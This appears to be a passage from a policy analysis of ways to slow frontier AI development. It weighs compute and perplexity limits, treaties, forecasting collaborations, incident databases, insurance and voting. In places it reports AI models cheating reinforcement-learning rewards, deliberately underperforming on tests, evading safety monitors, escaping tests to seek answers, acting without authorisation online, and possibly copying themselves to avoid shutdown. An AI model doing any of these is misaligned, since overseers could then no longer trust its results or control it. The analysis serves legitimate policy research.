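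On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, as Faisal reported.

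| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while barely changing its loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

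Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which it can sometimes get by cheating. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might then leap ahead when the limit rose.

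A perplexity limit could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If frontier labs follow the same pattern, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it could have a smaller effect because labs facing a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning than these developers did.

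Comparing labs is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Davidmanheim wrote that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that the correction was easy. But OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on different private code, and correcting for tokens does not fix that. An outside evaluator could give every lab the same secret text.

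A lab could also cheat. Ivanov gave the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable at everything else. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki's essay, like Altman and Brockman's, names no outside verifier.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the labs would check the results. His proposal resembles Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

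All of these measures have weaknesses.

| Measure | When a lab can know it | What it can miss | How a lab could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Before training | Better algorithms | Hide chips |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the model worse at predicting the test text |
| Capability score | After all training | Abilities that nobody tests | Make the model underperform |
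| Share of AI research done by AI | While research is under way | Faster progress by people | Relabel the work |

A limit based on capability scores comes too late to stop a lab from creating a dangerous model, though it could stop the lab from using or releasing it. A limit on computing power can apply before the model exists, but someone has to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. Using both would cover more cases than either alone. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred limits on computing power, followed by mandatory delays before labs use new models, because limits on individual models let research continue at full speed.

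### Objections to coordination

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, though many people doubt that inspectors could catch a determined cheat. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform the treaty's maximum of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, and 10²⁶ in about four months. Governments would therefore need chip sales records, informants and searches for smaller sites as well as satellites and electricity records. But a secret run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model weaker than the best already in use, so inspectors might have months to detect a more serious breach.

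Developers outside an agreement could also undermine it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the frontier within a couple of years. The pause of a year or two that Shulman described could therefore work with only those two countries, but a ban meant to last decades would need almost every country.

An agreement could also entrench today's leading companies. Under the draft treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models they had already trained, while a new company could not legally train a competitor. The treaty exempts small training runs, which protects researchers and hobbyists but does not help a start-up compete at the frontier. Governments could require the leading companies to sell access to their models on fair terms, or tax their extra profits.

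A limit on how capable models may be would stop the leader first and let others catch up, while a limit on speed, such as a fixed wait after each model, tends to preserve the leader's advantage. China would probably prefer a capability limit and the United States a speed limit, so the two might fail to agree even if both wanted to slow down and could fully verify compliance.

The most serious political objection is that enforcement would concentrate power. The draft treaty would let governments track AI researchers and inspect data centres, and would give two countries a veto over large training runs everywhere. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that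 obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. But someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible would see the treaty as giving governments dangerous new powers for little benefit.

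## Remedies if the obstacle is disagreement, and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

In the worked model, a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% values the race at 0.16 and a ban at 0. Better inspections would not persuade it to accept a ban, because it does not want the agreement that inspectors would be checking. People who want a slowdown must either give it reasons to raise its estimate or find rules that work whatever it believes.

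In theory, talking should resolve disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and all know each other's current estimates. Bostrom and colleagues considered this as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but doubted that real people start from the same assumptions or can make their honest estimates known to everyone. Competition makes honesty harder, because a lab gains when its rivals become more cautious.

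### What eight weeks of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to settle the disagreement about AI risk by discussion in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant worked for 31.

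| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

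Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Both groups also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

The organisers also asked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, but that average includes the case in which nobody finds such abilities. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and said real demonstrations would change their views.

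A demonstration would have to be striking. In the worked model, a developer prefers a ban to a race once the risk reaches about 2.7%. To raise someone's estimate from 0.12% to that level, an event must be about 23 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents could escape a test and attack a company, but the agents were looking for test answers, not copying themselves or resisting shutdown. The researchers could now ask the same 22 people whether the break-in changed their estimates.

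Such projects seldom bring participants around to the opposing view in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

People who disagree about AI's future can still agree on what to do. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. They all agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and public reports of safety incidents. Neither side had to change its long-term forecast to support these measures, none of which requires a slowdown.

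Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted a test of their own view. They wrote that their "normal technology" account will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do arrives and spreads within the next decade. The commitment is honest, but it can't serve as a warning, because any danger would already have arrived by then. The two sides are working on measures they could use to find out sooner.

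### Forecasts that depend on a test result

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters how particular test results would change their forecasts. The forecasts were about whether AI progress would become three times as fast once AI was doing AI research, and what would happen to society if it did.

They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the gains from larger computers and better algorithms. If an older method would need ten times the computing power to match a new model, effective compute has grown tenfold. The acceleration would count as having happened if, before 2029, effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

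| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The hypothetical result on month-long projects closed about four-fifths of the gap between the two groups on acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Both groups would have learned little from success on day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI to manage those by 2027. A useful test therefore needs a result that people do not already expect.

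The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. Both groups thought such events more likely if AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but their estimates rose by similar proportions, which widens the gap in percentage points. For example, if estimates of 18% and 0.5% both double, the gap grows from 17.5 points to 35.

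The pilot therefore came closest to settling how fast AI might improve, which matters less for a slowdown than how much harm it might do. Part of the remaining gap was over what a threefold acceleration would mean, since the experts generally took it to imply AGI and the superforecasters were split. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently, and METR itself called the results only suggestive.

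The method has worked better on narrower questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

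The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to bypass their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. People who doubt the danger and people who fear it can both use such estimates to choose safeguards.

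Evidence can also lower people's estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it did so.

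Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but some may have followed the group, since they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. It is still useful here because the forecasters had already said how they would respond to a larger effect. If AI raised the success rate fivefold in a repeat of the trial, their median estimate of epidemic risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

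### Incident reports and agreed thresholds

Real accidents may persuade people who distrust both theory and laboratory tests. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system American pilots use to report safety problems. CSIS called the database its cheapest recommendation.

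A database would need common definitions. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. Anthropic, as described earlier, found three escapes in more than 141,000 runs, or about 0.002%. Both figures could be accurate because the tests differed, but people worried about AI would quote the first and sceptics would quote the second. Reports need to state how many runs there were, what the model was supposed to do and what it could access.

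Once people agree on the evidence, they can agree on what actions it should trigger. Anthropic already ties some of its safeguards to thresholds. According to *AI and biological risk*, a model that reaches a given level of ability with biological and similar weapons must have the matching level of protection. But a company can change thresholds it sets for itself. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that safety research could inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow down, but it did not name a result that would justify a slowdown.

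A developer that would refuse a ban today can still find a threshold attractive, and can sign up to one without conceding that AI is dangerous. Suppose a sceptical developer in the worked model puts the risk at 1%. It thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will fail a certain safety test, in which case it would raise its estimate to 5%. An immediate ban would leave it worse off by 0.16. A promise by both developers to stop if AI fails the test would leave it better off by about 0.02, because the promise takes effect only if AI fails, and the race would then be worth −0.21 to it.

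At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the promise would still need enforcement. The developers would also have to let a third party run the test, since either developer might be tempted to make its own model fail or pass.

Thresholds should depend on results rather than dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A government that waited until 2030 to prepare its response would have been years late.

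### Making developers back their judgement with money

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, while compulsory insurance makes it pay premiums in advance, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's.

Suppose an insurer sees a 2% chance each year that a lab will cause $20 billion of damage, while the lab puts the chance at 0.1%. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium is $400 million, 20 times what the lab thinks is fair. The lab could offer to bear the first $5 billion of any loss, which would cut the premium by $100 million and, by the lab's own estimate, add only $5 million a year to its expected losses. A lab that had the money and still refused would probably be less confident than it claimed.

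In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argued that the developer willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers would counteract this, because they lose money when they are too optimistic. But overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance, so Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought governments would have to require it.

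He preferred a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in which rival labs could vote for the board and so influence one another's conduct. American nuclear operators set up a mutual and a safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one careless company could ruin them all. The institute's inspections now affect the mutual's premiums. However, the government can also revoke a nuclear plant's licence. A mutual owned by overconfident labs might also set its premiums too low.

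Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wanted insurers to reassess a developer whenever it started a new frontier training run. He thought the system would be working as intended if a company had to slow down because it could not afford the premium. Insurance could therefore slow a developer that saw no reason to slow down.

The main weakness of liability insurance is that the worst losses could be too large to cover. Trout put the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, while Weil cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or 800 times as much. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Weil accepted that premiums would not reflect such extreme risks, but he expected better security and monitoring to reduce those risks too.

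He also proposed that courts punish near misses. If a court found that an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $16 trillion disaster, it could order the developer to pay $1.6 billion even if the actual damage was small. But the court would have to estimate the probability that the experts dispute.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubted that insurers would do much to reduce even smaller risks. Cyber insurers have relied on questionnaires and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security has done little to lower premiums. AI insurers would have even less data and no agreed list of safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore preferred compulsory reporting, which could later help insurers too.

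Recent practice supports their caution. CSIS noted that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, and that OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of insurance cover. California's SB 53, which Schwarcz and Wolff otherwise praised, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that cause over $1 billion in damage. A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, also warned that liability does not solve the shortage of safety research, since the benefits go mostly to people other than those who do the research.

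### Letting a majority decide

A democratic law binds even the people who voted against it, and a law against superintelligence might pass a vote. Roussel and colleagues cited polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

Majority decisions also avoid the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, if any one of five people can take a harmful step alone, the chance that somebody will is 58%. If three of the five must agree, the chance falls to 3%. The same rule makes them equally unlikely to block a good step out of excessive caution.

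The 3% figure holds only if people make their mistakes independently. Voters who all follow the same misleading news would do no better than one person. Most voters also know less about AI than the people building it, and those polled were not told how long they might have to wait for new medicines. Someone with a fatal illness could lose the vote and die because of the delay. A majority vote in the United States also cannot bind China.

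One compromise is to let voters or legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and let experts measure the risk. This separates a disagreement about values from one about facts, but does not settle the facts. Under a legal limit of 1%, the worried group in the 2023 collaboration would have stopped AI development and the sceptics would have allowed it.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A government that sees little risk will either refuse a treaty or agree to one with so many exceptions that it changes nothing. Such a treaty can do harm if the other side trusts it. In the worked model, a developer that puts the risk at 20% and holds back while its rival builds ends up 0.60 worse off than if it had raced. If the worried side mistakes disagreement for distrust, it could lose that much as well as the years spent negotiating.

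The opposite mistake is to keep offering evidence to people who are already convinced. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such firms need a different market or a way to bind themselves, such as limits on their resources. In the worked model, raising both developers' risk estimates from 5% to 9% lowers the value of the race from −0.21 to −0.58, but each still does better by building, whatever the other does.

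More evidence does help once both developers' risk estimates pass 10%, because the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. The higher the estimates go, the less assurance each developer needs that the other will stop. Persuasion can therefore replace some enforcement, but it has to reach both sides. A worried developer still has reason to race against an unworried one unless it can pay that developer to stop.

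Greater fear can also weaken an agreement that relies on a threat to resume the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause in which the leading side threatens to restart if its rival cheats. If racing at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat, so even perfect monitoring cannot deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research. If that initial risk is only 28%, the threat is believable at once, but the pause is worth less to both sides, and at the same monitoring cost they can sustain it for only a few days.

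Since the diagnosis is uncertain, the safest first steps are those that help in several cases. Here "competition" means that the main actors are in a prisoner's dilemma, "disagreement" means that none of them thinks a slowdown is worthwhile, and "unequal beliefs" means that only some of them do.

| Remedy | Competition | Disagreement | Lack of assurance | Unequal beliefs | Cases in which it can help |
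|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections and penalties | Yes | No | Yes, with few penalties | Only if the unworried side gains something | Three |
| Inspections without penalties | Only if they catch cheating quickly | No | Yes | No | Two |
| Tests with forecasts made in advance | If both estimates rise far enough | Yes, if the results are alarming | Yes, by reducing the confidence needed | Yes, if the unworried side accepts the test | Four |
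| Incident reporting | If both estimates rise far enough | Yes, if the incidents are alarming | Yes, by showing that rivals see the same danger | Yes | Four |
| Agreed thresholds for stopping | With enforcement | Yes | Yes, if each side sees the other's results | Yes | Four |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Partly, if rivals must pay too | Yes, for insurable harm | No | Partly, by raising costs for the unworried | Three |
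| Majority decision | Within one country | Within one country, if voters are worried | Within one country | Within one country | Four |
| Payment from the worried side | No | No | No | Yes | One |
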